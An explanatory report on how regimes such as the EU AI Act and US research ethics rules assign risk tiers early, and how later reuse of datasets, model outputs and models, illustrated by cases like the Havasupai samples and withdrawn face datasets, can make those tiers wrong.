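# Risk Tiers and Downstream Reuse: How Regimes That Classify Risk Early Handle Harms That Come Later

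## How risk tiers are set and how later reuse can make them wrong

A risk tier is a category that a rule assigns to a study, a dataset or an AI system to determine which duties or reviews apply. Regulators use tiers because they cannot examine everything with equal care. In the United States, ethics boards look closely at a drug trial and barely, if at all, at an anonymous survey. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on others, requires in a few cases only that people be told they are dealing with a machine, and leaves the rest alone. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, sorts these uses into four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count three because they do not treat limited risk as a separate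 level.

Most AI systems fall in or near the lowest risk tier. *Risk levels*, a guide to the Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists email spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games as ordinary cases with few or no duties.

An assessor usually sets the risk tier once, for one described use. Data, results and models continue to circulate afterwards, and any later use outside the one assessed is downstream reuse. The duties attached to the original tier can then stay in place, even if they fit the new use badly, until a rule requires someone to reassess the risk.

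The phrase "minimal risk" has two meanings, so a study and a chatbot can both carry the label after passing quite different tests. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), which contains the US rules on research with human participants, uses it for risk to participants no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. In summaries of the AI Act, it names the lowest tier, which has no mandatory requirements.

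### What fixes a tier

Four inputs settle the matter: the object assessed, the moment, the declared use, and the party who answers for it.

A risk tier may apply to a study, a dataset, a system or a model. An ethics board rates a study, but does not separately rate the dataset that the study leaves behind. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models according to their capabilities. A GPAI model can do a wide range of tasks, and a system is the finished product built around a model. Companies can therefore build one model into thousands of systems, each with its own tier.

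Risk tiers are usually set early. Ethics boards rule on a study before it starts, and companies classify AI systems before the systems first reach the EU market. *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) examined how regulators of banks, food and the environment score the firms they supervise, and found that assessors mostly do not record whether they expect a score to rise or fall. Canada's banking regulator was an exception. It required supervisors to note the "direction of travel" and the period over which they expected the change. Without such a note, nobody reading the file later can tell whether the assessor expected the tier to last.

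The declared use is a statement of what a system or dataset is for. In the AI Act this is the intended purpose, the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes something similar for data, a questionnaire that asks a dataset's creators which tasks people should and should not use it for. A provider's legal duties can depend on such paperwork. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss on draft guidance from the European Commission, advises providers of multi-purpose systems to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts, or else accept the high-risk duties.

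A general-purpose model has no single declared use, so the AI Act relies on the amount of computation used to train it. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations, such as multiplications, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and may pose risks to society at large.

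Under the AI Act, responsibility falls mainly on the provider, who develops a system or model and puts it on the market. The deployer, who uses a system professionally, also has duties. Providers do much of the classifying themselves. They may even take a system in a listed area such as employment out of the high tier if they judge that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues think this could allow what they call "risk hacking". A provider could choose a method that assigns zero probability to any harm that has never appeared in its data, and then collect very little data.

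### Reuse of data, outputs and models

Data reuse is the oldest form of downstream reuse. DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, two collections of images of people that researchers used to develop recognition software, were retracted after complaints. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), copies stayed online, and people added masks to the faces in some of them so that facial recognition would work better during the pandemic. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of dataset practice in machine learning, cites a finding that hundreds of researchers were still citing and using copies of retracted face datasets months later.

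A system's outputs can also be reused in ways that make its tier wrong. Take a customer service chatbot that writes a short note on each caller. Its tier was set on the assumption that a human agent reads the note and then forgets it. If a bank later feeds the notes into its lending decisions, the chatbot has not changed, but its text now helps decide who gets credit, and the AI Act puts credit scoring in the high-risk tier. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues more generally that a model rated low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes inside a larger decision pipeline. The paper is a policy brief and measures no cases, so it shows that this is possible but not how common it is.

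Reusing a model can mean changing it or only using it for a different purpose. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on additional data, usually with far less computation than the original training took.

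Someone could make the chatbot rank job applicants by fine-tuning its model on old hiring decisions, or by prompting it to rank them without changing the weights. The system might behave the same way in both cases, but a rule could treat them differently. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a deployer of a high-risk system could steer it with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, and then argue that this was not a substantial modification, the AI Act's term for an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose.

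These routes also connect. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) points out that models can retain training samples and may allow people to reconstruct them, so a problem in a dataset can pass into every model built on it.

### Three ways for a tier to fail

A tier was *wrong at the start* if it was mistaken given the facts available when the assessor set it. For example, the chatbot's tier would be wrong at the start if its provider classified it as a plain customer service tool despite having pilot records of bank staff already using the notes to judge loan applications.

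A tier is *overtaken by change* if it was right when the assessor set it but reuse has since changed the risk. Here, nobody was considering lending at launch, and the bank's reuse began a year later.

A harm was *left out by rule* if it was foreseeable but the rules barred the assessor from counting it. A clear example is the long-range effects clause in the US research rules, under which ethics boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as research risks.

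These errors need different repairs. More careful assessors, or outside checks on them, would catch tiers that are wrong at the start, but not tiers that become wrong later. Those need a reclassification trigger, an event that obliges someone to assess the tier again. If the rule itself excludes a harm, a second assessment under the same rule will exclude it again.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a risk tier was wrong at the start or became wrong through later change, because the answer depends on what the assessor could have known. The AI Act partly addresses this with the concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which in the European Commission's *Article 3* text covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A provider therefore cannot treat every later use as unforeseeable,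 though how far ahead it must look is a matter of judgement.

### A worked example

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, without fixing how to combine them. The simplest reading is expected harm: multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity, and add up the results. Gasiola and colleagues write it as

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E),

where E runs over the possible events, P(E) is the probability of an event and s(E) the severity of its harm.

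Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that a system belongs in the high tier if its expected harm is above 5. The chatbot's declared use, answering customers, contributes 1, which puts it well within a low tier. The one plausible reuse, by the bank for its loans, is 20% likely and would do harm of 30, so it adds 0.2 × 30 = 6. That brings the total to 7, which puts the chatbot in the high tier. The result depends heavily on the probability of reuse. The total exceeds 5 once that probability is above about 13%, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether it is.

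If assessors counted every reuse they could think of, nearly any system would go into the high tier, even a spam filter. For example, the declared use of a harmless system might also contribute 1. If an assessor lists ten speculative reuses and gives each a 5% chance and a harm of 10, each adds 0.5, and together they add 5. The total is 6, which puts the system in the high tier because the list is long.

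If those 5% figures were sound, the high tier would be correct. Ten independent 5% chances give a 40% chance that at least one comes true, which is a strong claim about a spam filter. But people tend to write down numbers like 5% when they have no evidence. At 0.5% each, the ten reuses would add only 0.5, and the total would be 1.5.

Something close to this has happened in research ethics. The National Research Council's *Determining Minimal Risk in Social and Behavioral Research* (2014) reports evidence that many boards focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. They worry about "the eggshell participant", treating the risk to the most fragile conceivable person as the risk to everyone. The council found that this slowed reviews and led boards to demand changes to guard against remote risks, and that these changes could damage a study's scientific validity or block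 it altogether.

Expected harm can also set a tier too low. A catastrophe with a harm of 3,000 and a probability of 0.1% adds only 3, so a system with a declared use of 1 would total 4 and stay in the low tier. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot and argue that the AI Act in effect tests severity first and probability afterwards. With a severity cut-off of 20, say, the loan reuse and the catastrophe would both still count, while the ten speculative reuses would not. But the cut-off would also exclude small harms that occur very often and can add up to something serious, such as a slight effect on mood from each of many social media posts, so no formula settles which reuses to count.

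### When harm shows that a rating was mistaken

A tier is a judgement about odds, so harm after a low rating does not by itself show that the rating was mistaken. If the chance of the loan reuse were only 10%, it would add 3 to the expected harm, for a total of 4, and the low tier would be correct. Among a hundred such chatbots, all correctly rated, about ten would end up in lending decisions and do harm of 30 each. Those ten cases would be real harms but not misclassifications, though they may be a good argument for the separate step of lowering the threshold.

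In a single case, the useful evidence is what the assessor knew or could easily have found out. Pilot records that already showed the reuse suggest that the tier was wrong from the start, while a contract with the bank signed a year after launch suggests that a later change made it wrong. To show that a harm was left out by rule, one would need the wording of the rule and some sign that people foresaw the harm. Across many cases, the evidence is how often the reuse happened. If thirty of the hundred chatbots ended up in lending, the 10% estimate was probably too low.

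That last test needs a number for comparison, which regimes seldom provide. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major AI framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a system meets it. Gasiola and colleagues suggest asking for estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would at least make it harder to pick the most convenient one.

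### Five regimes compared

A system's risk tier can change through reuse or because lawmakers redraw the categories. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 added prohibited practices and delayed the high-risk duties. Those duties will apply to the Act's listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 25* governs what happens when someone other than the provider changes a system.

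| Regime | What it classifies | When | On what declared use | What reopens the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research ethics review | A study with human participants | Before the study starts | The research plan | Changes that investigators must report to the board under the HHS text; yearly review for some studies |
| EU data protection law | A use of personal data | At collection, or before risky processing begins | The purpose specified at collection | A new, incompatible purpose, or a change in the risk |
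| EU AI Act: systems | An AI system | Before it first reaches the EU market | The provider's intended purpose | A new purpose that makes the system high-risk; a substantial modification of a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act: compute thresholds | A general-purpose AI model | When training passes, or is sure to pass, 10^25 FLOP | None; compute stands in for capability | Designation by the European Commission; a modification using more than a third of the original training compute |
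| Companies' pre-release testing | A model and its safeguards | Before release | The company's own forecast of use and misuse | Whatever the company's policy names, typically a more capable model |

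## Research ethics review: exempt studies, minimal risk and long-range effects

Ethics review in the United States grew out of medical experiments that harmed the people in them. An institutional review board, usually a committee at a university or hospital, must approve most research on people that the federal government runs or pays for. The boards apply the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal departments have adopted. Its drafters were thinking mainly of patients and volunteers. A project that trains a model on old records recruits neither, and most such projects leave the process before a board has evaluated them.

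### One study, question by question

Suppose a university team wins a federal grant to build a model that predicts which hospital patients will need extra care next year. The team plans to train it on 200,000 old patient records. Hospitals and insurers could later use the model to decide who gets a place in a care programme.

The federal grant brings the team under the Common Rule, which usually doesn't cover a company that builds the same model with its own money. HHS (1981) considered covering all human research at any institution that took its research funds, but dropped the idea after most commenters on the point objected and its lawyers found no clear mandate in the statute. According to Doerr and Meeder (2022), in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*, many institutions have since chosen to apply the rule to all their research, and Maryland and New York require it.

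eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's up-to-date text of the rule, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The hospital wrote its records to treat patients, so collecting them was not research. Training the model is research, though some people argue that feeding data to an algorithm only produces a tool. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a group of outside experts who advised HHS, considered that argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). The committee accepted it only for a tool that will never leave its original dataset. It compared a tool meant for other people to a new diagnostic test and wanted the same oversight for both.

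The Common Rule applies only to research involving human subjects. A human subject is a living person with whom the investigator interacts, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains, uses, analyses or generates. Information is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. So if a hospital removes the names from 200,000 records and keeps the key linking them to patients, research on those records may involve no human subjects, and the Common Rule would then not apply.

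The word "readily" matters because someone who combines the records with other data may still be able to name the patients. The rule requires the departments that share it to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year, and then at least every four years. In October 2022 SACHRP called this re-examination overdue. The requirement and the definition were both still in the rule in June 2026.

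Is the study exempt? If the team does handle identifiable records, it may still be doing exempt research, which US rules free from most or all board review. The relevant exemption covers secondary research, meaning research on information that someone first collected for another purpose. A study needs to meet only one of four conditions:

- The information is publicly available.
- The team records it without identities, and does not contact or re-identify anyone.
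- The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, already governs the use.
- A federal agency is studying data that the government collected for other reasons, under federal privacy laws.

The 1974 rules contained no exemptions, according to the National Academies. HHS added them in 1981 for kinds of research that normally carry little or no risk to participants, so that boards could focus on the projects that most needed attention. Meeder and Doerr (2025) explain in *Our Theater of Anonymity* that the exemption for records used to cover only existing data but now also covers data that hospitals have yet to collect. They report that boards are moving chart reviews and large health-data studies into the exempt category, which has no consent requirement.

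The team could build much the same model from any of the sources below, and each would lead to a different level of review.

| How the team gets its data | Where the study ends up | What protects the people in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Records without names; the hospital keeps the key | Outside the rule, with no human subject | Nothing in the Common Rule |
| Named records, which the team copies without names | Exempt | The condition that the team will not contact or re-identify anyone |
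| Posts that anyone can read online | Exempt, or outside the rule | Nothing in the Common Rule |
| Named records that HIPAA covers | Exempt | HIPAA |
| Named records that fit no exemption | Board review, probably the short form | Checks on privacy and fair selection; probably no consent |
| New readings from a wearable device that the team is developing | Board review | Consent, as well as the checks above |

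The risk tier therefore follows from how the team obtained the data, but the harm to future patients depends on how hospitals use the model, which is the same in every row.

Publishing a dataset makes later exemptions easier to obtain. Once the records are public, another team can describe its project as research on publicly available information, whatever its purpose. The condition against re-identifying people applies to the investigator whose exemption depended on it, not to anyone who later downloads the data.

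SACHRP expected that a study that fits no exemption would probably still count as minimal risk, because the research rules measure minimal risk against daily life, and the collection and use of data are now part of everyone's life. Oddly, this means that the more data companies and governments gather about people, the more risk a study can carry and still count as minimal.

Many minimal-risk studies qualify for expedited review, in which one experienced board member may approve a study alone but only the full board may reject it. SACHRP thought that a board would very likely waive consent, because the team could not practicably do the research without a waiver.

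Expedited studies also need no yearly review unless the board asks for one, and neither do studies that have reached the data analysis stage. Boards mainly re-examine studies at yearly review, so the rule removes the most obvious occasion for reclassifying the studies most likely to produce reusable datasets and models. Investigators must still report proposed changes and unanticipated problems, but if an insurer adopts a model from the study two years later, the study has not changed. The board could suspend the research, but that would not stop others who already run the model.

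The board must find, among other things, that the study minimises risks to participants, that those risks are reasonable compared with the benefits and the importance of the knowledge, that participants are selected fairly, and that privacy protections are adequate. Most of the patients whom the finished model will rank are not participants.

### Where the long-range effects clause came from

The long-range effects clause is a single sentence in the paragraph on risks and benefits. When a board weighs the risks of a study, it "should not consider possible long-range effects" of applying the findings. The clause's only example is an effect on public policy.

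The sentence goes back to a national commission that Congress created in 1974 to study research on people. In its recommendations, published in the Federal Register (1978), the commission advised boards to count only the risks and benefits of conducting the research. As an example of what to leave out, it gave an effect on public policy "affecting a segment of the population". The drafters evidently excluded effects on groups deliberately.

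The commission thought that an institution might still weigh such effects when deciding whether to allow a study, and that the board could advise it. HHS adopted the exclusion in 1981 but left the board's advisory role out of the rule. Under the current text, an institution's officials may turn down a study that the board has approved, but they need not ask about its long-range effects.

Some commenters on the 1979 draft rules called the clause unclear and wanted HHS to delete it, while a few supported it. HHS replied in the final rules that boards should consider the risks and benefits of conducting a study, not its possible long-range effects on public policy. The clause is broader than that reply because it covers any effect of applying the knowledge a study produces.

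Why the commission wanted the exclusion is less certain. Drawing on the commission's reports and interviews with its members, Doerr and Meeder suggest that researchers feared worries about the public good would block vital studies. Their main quotation comes from Albert Jonsen, a commission member, who warned of a "slippery slope", but he was talking about the principle of justice in research, not this clause.

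There are good arguments for the clause, whatever its history. A board that could reject a study for its likely effect on policy would have a political veto. A commenter on a blog post by PRIMR, an association of research ethics professionals, recalled a meeting that convinced them some board staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful.

Boards may also lack the expertise to assess long-range effects. Many commenters on the 1979 draft doubted that boards could judge even whether a study's methods suited its aims, and HHS dropped that requirement from the final rules. Forecasting what governments and companies will do with a finding is harder. The National Research Council's evidence that boards already dwell on remote harms to participants is another reason for caution, since considering long-range effects would give them many more.

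### Harm to groups and predictable misuse

The clause limits which risks a board may weigh, but not which benefits. In PRIMR's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022), Elisa Hurley, the association's executive director at the time, points out that boards count the general knowledge a study promises as a benefit but may not count biased or careless uses of that knowledge as a risk. A board can therefore count better care for thousands of future patients as a benefit of the hospital model, but must not count possible worse care for some of them as a risk.

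Hurley uses the same case as Doerr and Meeder to show what this can mean. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that helped hospitals and insurers choose patients for extra care. Its designers used past spending on patients to measure how sick they were. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting this would raise the percentage of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

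The university team in the example could make the same mistake without harming anyone through its use of the 200,000 records. A reviewer could catch it without forecasting public policy, by asking what the model predicts and whether that is a fair measure of need. But a tool like the one Obermeyer studied may never go before an ethics board, so changing the clause might not have helped those patients.

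Doerr and Meeder add that harm can reach people who do not see themselves as members of the group. A model may place someone in a category based on shared health characteristics, and a doctor or a benefits office may then act on that category. They also argue that the clause conflicts with the Belmont Report, the 1970s statement of principles behind US research ethics. SACHRP notes that the Belmont Report recognises risks to families and society, although it gives special weight to risks to participants.

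Misuse can be just as foreseeable. Hurley's example is a 2017 study whose authors claimed that an algorithm could recognise sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Critics worried that governments that punish homosexuality could use it. This could endanger people who had no part in the study, even though the people in the training photographs might not be harmed.

Boards interpret the clause differently. Doerr and Meeder describe some professionals who treat it as absolute and others who think "should not" leaves more room than "cannot". Some institutions have set up boards that are free to consider long-range effects. Doerr and Meeder base this account on their own experience and conversations with colleagues, and they call for a survey because so little is known about practice. SACHRP believed most boards would take the clause to exclude group harms such as profiling, but it had no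 count of those boards either.

SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (March 2022) recommended that boards consider risks to people outside a study when those risks are more than minimal. It also proposed a test of "causal proximity", meaning how directly the harm comes from the research. One example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with criminal records. A board should consider that the study might stigmatise the families of such teenagers. If the results led the authorities to put those families under closer surveillance, that harm would fall outside the board's concern because it depends on later decisions by other people.

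The test is workable, but it excludes most harm from downstream reuse almost by definition, because reuse nearly always involves a later decision by someone else. SACHRP acknowledged that a harm can be highly probable and still causally remote, so an insurer's use of the hospital model would probably count as remote even if the insurer had already announced its plans.

### Can boards use the importance of the knowledge instead?

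The reader who mentioned gun control also suggested a way around the clause, which only stops boards from counting long-range effects as risks. Boards must still weigh risks against "the importance of the knowledge". The reader argued that if a study would foreseeably lead to people losing benefits or going to prison, its importance may be negative, and boards can already take that into account.

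The wording leaves room for a board to count a long-range harm against a study's benefits, but the history gives that reading less support. In its 1981 explanation, HHS advised boards to leave long-range policy effects out when evaluating both risks and benefits, so counting the harm against the benefits goes against what the department said it meant. The 1978 commission also thought that a board should not stop a study that poses no significant risk to participants merely because the knowledge seemed of marginal importance. Most AI studies on existing data are low-risk in this sense.

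If negative importance could outweigh everything else, a board could reject a study with no risk to participants because of what others might do with it, and the clause would have no effect. Otherwise, the argument would rarely change a decision. Either way, it helps only with studies that reach a board, which exempt studies do not. Deleting the clause would not help with exempt studies either, so every exempt row of the table would stay the same.

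### What SACHRP advised, and what has followed

SACHRP approved its first advice on AI on July 21, 2022, and HHS published it as *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*. The committee could not agree on background wording to describe AI, but it concluded that much AI research complies with the rules without necessarily protecting people adequately. It said that the rules' approach was "not necessarily wrong" but dated from before large-scale data and AI were common.

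Its recommendations went to the Secretary of HHS and mostly concerned matters that an individual board cannot settle. It asked the department to carry out the promised re-examination of identifiability, and to reconsider the line between public and private information now that people must often share information to take part in ordinary life. It also asked for guidance under which HHS would consider predictable benefits and harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund.

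That last proposal would move the question from the ethics board to the funder. SACHRP thought institutions also had some responsibility, but warned that leaving the matter to them would produce uneven protections, with better-protected people gaining at the expense of others. The longer October version kept these recommendations and added the comparison with diagnostic tests.

The government has since done little to change the rules. The HHS office that oversees them held an exploratory workshop on human research with AI in 2024, according to the HHS site. HHS then terminated SACHRP, effective March 31, 2025. *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025) called the end of the committee, which dated from 2003, a remarkable development. The committee's advice, which was never binding, is still online. In June 2026 the eCFR still contained the exemption for secondary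 research and the clause as Doerr and Meeder had quoted it four years earlier.

In 2025 Meeder and Doerr argued that removing names has become a "theater of anonymity", since almost all data can be traced back to people, and that boards should consult the communities most likely to be affected. Meeder and Doerr do not assume that communities will want more caution, since many people in rare-disease groups would accept a greater loss of privacy in return for research.

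A commentary in Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* objects that researchers must decide which groups a study could harm before they can consult them, and may rely on familiar social categories that do not match the people actually at risk. It also warns that new review bodies may communicate badly and apply rules unevenly, and notes that there is still no strong evidence that complying with the existing boards protects participants.

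### Dual-use biology, where reviewers do ask about misuse

Hurley writes that research oversight does not usually address misuse, and calls the oversight of dangerous biology a notable exception. Dual-use research of concern is life sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. A 2014 federal policy required institutions to check for it in projects that used any of 15 listed agents and toxins. If such a project might produce one of seven listed effects, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit, a committee at the institution assessed how people could misuse the results. The institution and the funder then agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, which could include limits on how the team communicated its findings.

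The policy shows that reviewers can consider misuse without considering every possible use. This was workable largely because institutions could use short lists to decide when to ask about misuse. Nobody has an equally short list of datasets or prediction models that could hurt people, and the harm from a hospital model would come from ordinary use as much as from misuse.

In May 2024, the White House science office issued a broader replacement for the policy, which was to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that gave the office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 text, so that text may no longer apply.

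### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has tested a remedy that works through grant funding and leaves the Common Rule unchanged. *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, describes the review process's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme at the university and reviewed 41 proposals. PRIMR traces the model to an earlier review programme at Microsoft Research.

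Applicants write a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to people elsewhere in the world, and commit to ways of reducing those risks. A panel of academics from several fields reads the statement and can ask for changes. The team receives its grant only after completing the process. Because funding triggers the review, it applies regardless of whether the data contain names or the Common Rule classes the study as exempt. The university team would have to answer questions about its hospital model whichever row of the table it was in.

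The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the involvement of different kinds of people in planning the research, dual use, and who was represented in the datasets. In a follow-up survey, every researcher who answered was willing to submit future projects, and 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Few people answered, so the 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 37% to 77%.

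These results show that the process is tolerable and that researchers think it changes some projects. They are weaker evidence that it prevents harm, because the researchers were reporting on themselves to colleagues who ran a process that controlled their grants, and the study did not track how other people used the projects' results. The study also covered only one year at one wealthy university, so it provides little evidence of how a smaller institution would find enough panel members.

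The review takes place once, before the work begins. A panel could ask the hospital team why it was using past spending as a measure of need, and could require a better one. If an insurer adopted the model two years later, the panel would not learn of it, and the team would have no duty to report it.

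## Research datasets that were reused: cases and access controls

Once a research team has shared its data, the ethics board that approved the collection usually cannot control what other people do with it. Any further protection has to come from conditions attached to the data, such as a licence or an agreement that each user signs. The cases below range from blood samples taken in the 1990s to children's brain scans reported in the news in 2026.

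### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. In 1989 members of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was becoming more common among them. More than half of the tribe's adults had the disease. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, and between 1990 and 1994 their team took blood from about 400 people, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, but the figures in *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* add up to only about 230.

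In May 1990 the Havasupai tribal council authorised a study of whether the tribe's genes were linked to diabetes. According to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*, the ethics board at the researchers' university approved research on diabetes and schizophrenia. The consent form was broader still, and let the researchers "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The people who gave blood believed they were agreeing only to diabetes research.

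The team found no genetic link and dropped the diabetes work in 1991 without telling the tribe. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration history, and the university team gave outside researchers access to them. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 because she happened to attend a dissertation presentation.

The harm did not depend on anyone knowing whose blood was whose. Mental illness carried a heavy stigma among the Havasupai, and members said they would never have agreed to research on it. A claim about inbreeding reflects on the whole tribe, including members who gave no blood.

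The approval of the schizophrenia research was wrong from the start, because anyone who compared it with what the researchers told donors could have seen that the two didn't match. The inbreeding and migration studies went beyond what the board had approved, so they are closer to cases where later changes make a risk tier outdated. In either case, a board that read the long-range effects clause strictly might have had to ignore the harm to the tribe.

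No reclassification trigger seems to have operated at any point. The tribe sued in 2004, and a trial court ruled against the plaintiffs because they had not given proper notice of their claims. An appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Johnsen, revived the case on the notice question without deciding whether the reuse was lawful. In April 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and to work with the tribe on health and education, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). The tribe also got the samples back. University officials denied wrongdoing, Inside Higher Ed reported.

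### Faces from the web and from a campus

Microsoft researchers built the face-recognition dataset MS-Celeb-1M by listing a million supposed celebrities, choosing 100,000 of them and collecting their pictures with search engines. The list included private people, among them journalists and outspoken privacy advocates, according to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), by a team at Cornell.

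Researchers recorded DukeMTMC, footage of students on Duke University's campus, in 2014 to test software that follows people from one camera to the next. Duke's ethics board had approved a protocol, but the researchers departed from it by filming outdoors and releasing the footage without protections. Microsoft probably needed no board's approval for its dataset, because it is a private company and was working with public pictures.

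Other researchers then found new uses for both collections. They cropped the Duke footage into a new dataset, DukeMTMC-ReID, for testing person re-identification, the task of recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. The technique is useful for surveillance, and the new dataset became much more popular than the original. The Duke team had never worked on facial recognition and had not meant the footage for it.

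Duke researchers and Microsoft took down their datasets in spring 2019, after an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace drew attention to them. One of the Duke researchers apologised. Microsoft told a reporter that the "research challenge is over".

The people in the pictures lost control of images they had never agreed to share with researchers. People whom later systems watched or misidentified may have suffered more, but nobody has traced a particular injury to either dataset. Doing so would be hard because companies seldom disclose what data they used to train a product.

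If releasing MS-Celeb-1M counts as giving it a low risk rating, that rating was wrong from the start, because the dataset's makers could have checked who was on the list. The Duke case is less clear because the board approved a plan that the researchers did not follow, so the tier may have been right for the study as described. The later surveillance research was a separate problem that would have arisen even if the team had kept to the protocol.

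Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW, is a clearer example of a dataset whose use changed while its photographs stayed the same. Researchers released it in 2007 to test whether software could tell if two photographs showed the same person. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), which traces the history of all three datasets, shows that the best reported accuracy on the easiest version of the task rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% by 2021. As the software improved, companies began using LFW to advertise it. Commercial systems produced 3 of the 38 results added to the LFW website before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019 the site's managers added a warning against using the test to judge commercial products, though no rule required them to.

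### What happened after the withdrawals

Peng and his colleagues at Princeton studied how people use datasets after their release. They chose three from a list of 54 face and person recognition datasets: LFW, the most cited over time, and the two most cited datasets that their makers had withdrawn. They then looked for derivatives, which are datasets or models that other people built from the originals, and for papers that cited any of these. Peng read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which data each had used.

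| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or its derivatives | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 | Never withdrawn |

The two withdrawn datasets still appeared 127 times in sampled papers from 2020, the year after their makers removed them. The samples covered about a fifth of the citing papers, so the total for that year was probably above 600.

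Most of this use involved derived datasets. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers counted 135 papers that used the Duke footage after its removal, at least 116 of which used a derived version. By 2021 the team could no longer find a copy of the original Duke data, but its images were still available in two derived datasets. The original MS-Celeb-1M dataset remained available on two public file-sharing sites.

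Of the 41 derivatives that the team found across the three datasets, 21 made a new application possible. Seven added labels to the people pictured, including gender, race and, in at least one case, "attractiveness". None of the three datasets' creators could approve or refuse such changes, and they might not have heard about them.

These counts are lower bounds because the researchers had no systematic way to find every derivative and did not look at use outside published research, where most commercial products would be. The study also cannot show how much a withdrawal achieved. Some researchers may have stopped using the Duke footage in 2019, but the study does not estimate how many more papers would have used it if it had stayed online.

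### Children's data and "race science"

The makers of the face datasets had barely tried to control who used them, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did try with data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. From 2015, researchers followed more than 11,000 children with brain scans, clinical tests and DNA samples, and told families they would guard the data closely.

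Other scientists can use the records, with names removed, if NIH approves. Applicants must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists, have an institution's backing, and explain the planned research. NIH also discourages research that could promote negative stereotypes about a group, so in this case officials had foreseen the harm and had a rule against it.

McIntire (2026) described how a small group got round the rule in the New York Times article *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*. In April 2018 Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked NIH for data on about 9,500 children from an earlier study in Philadelphia. He said he was studying sex differences in brain size and cognitive ability. Emails that came out in a later lawsuit show that a collaborator, John Fuerst, had called this "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing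 the intelligence of races.

In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst and two others published a paper claiming that, among people of mixed race, those with more European ancestry were more intelligent, probably because of their genes. The next month NIH ordered Pesta to stop work and opened an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still open, it approved his request for the ABCD data. NIH did not respond when the Times asked why.

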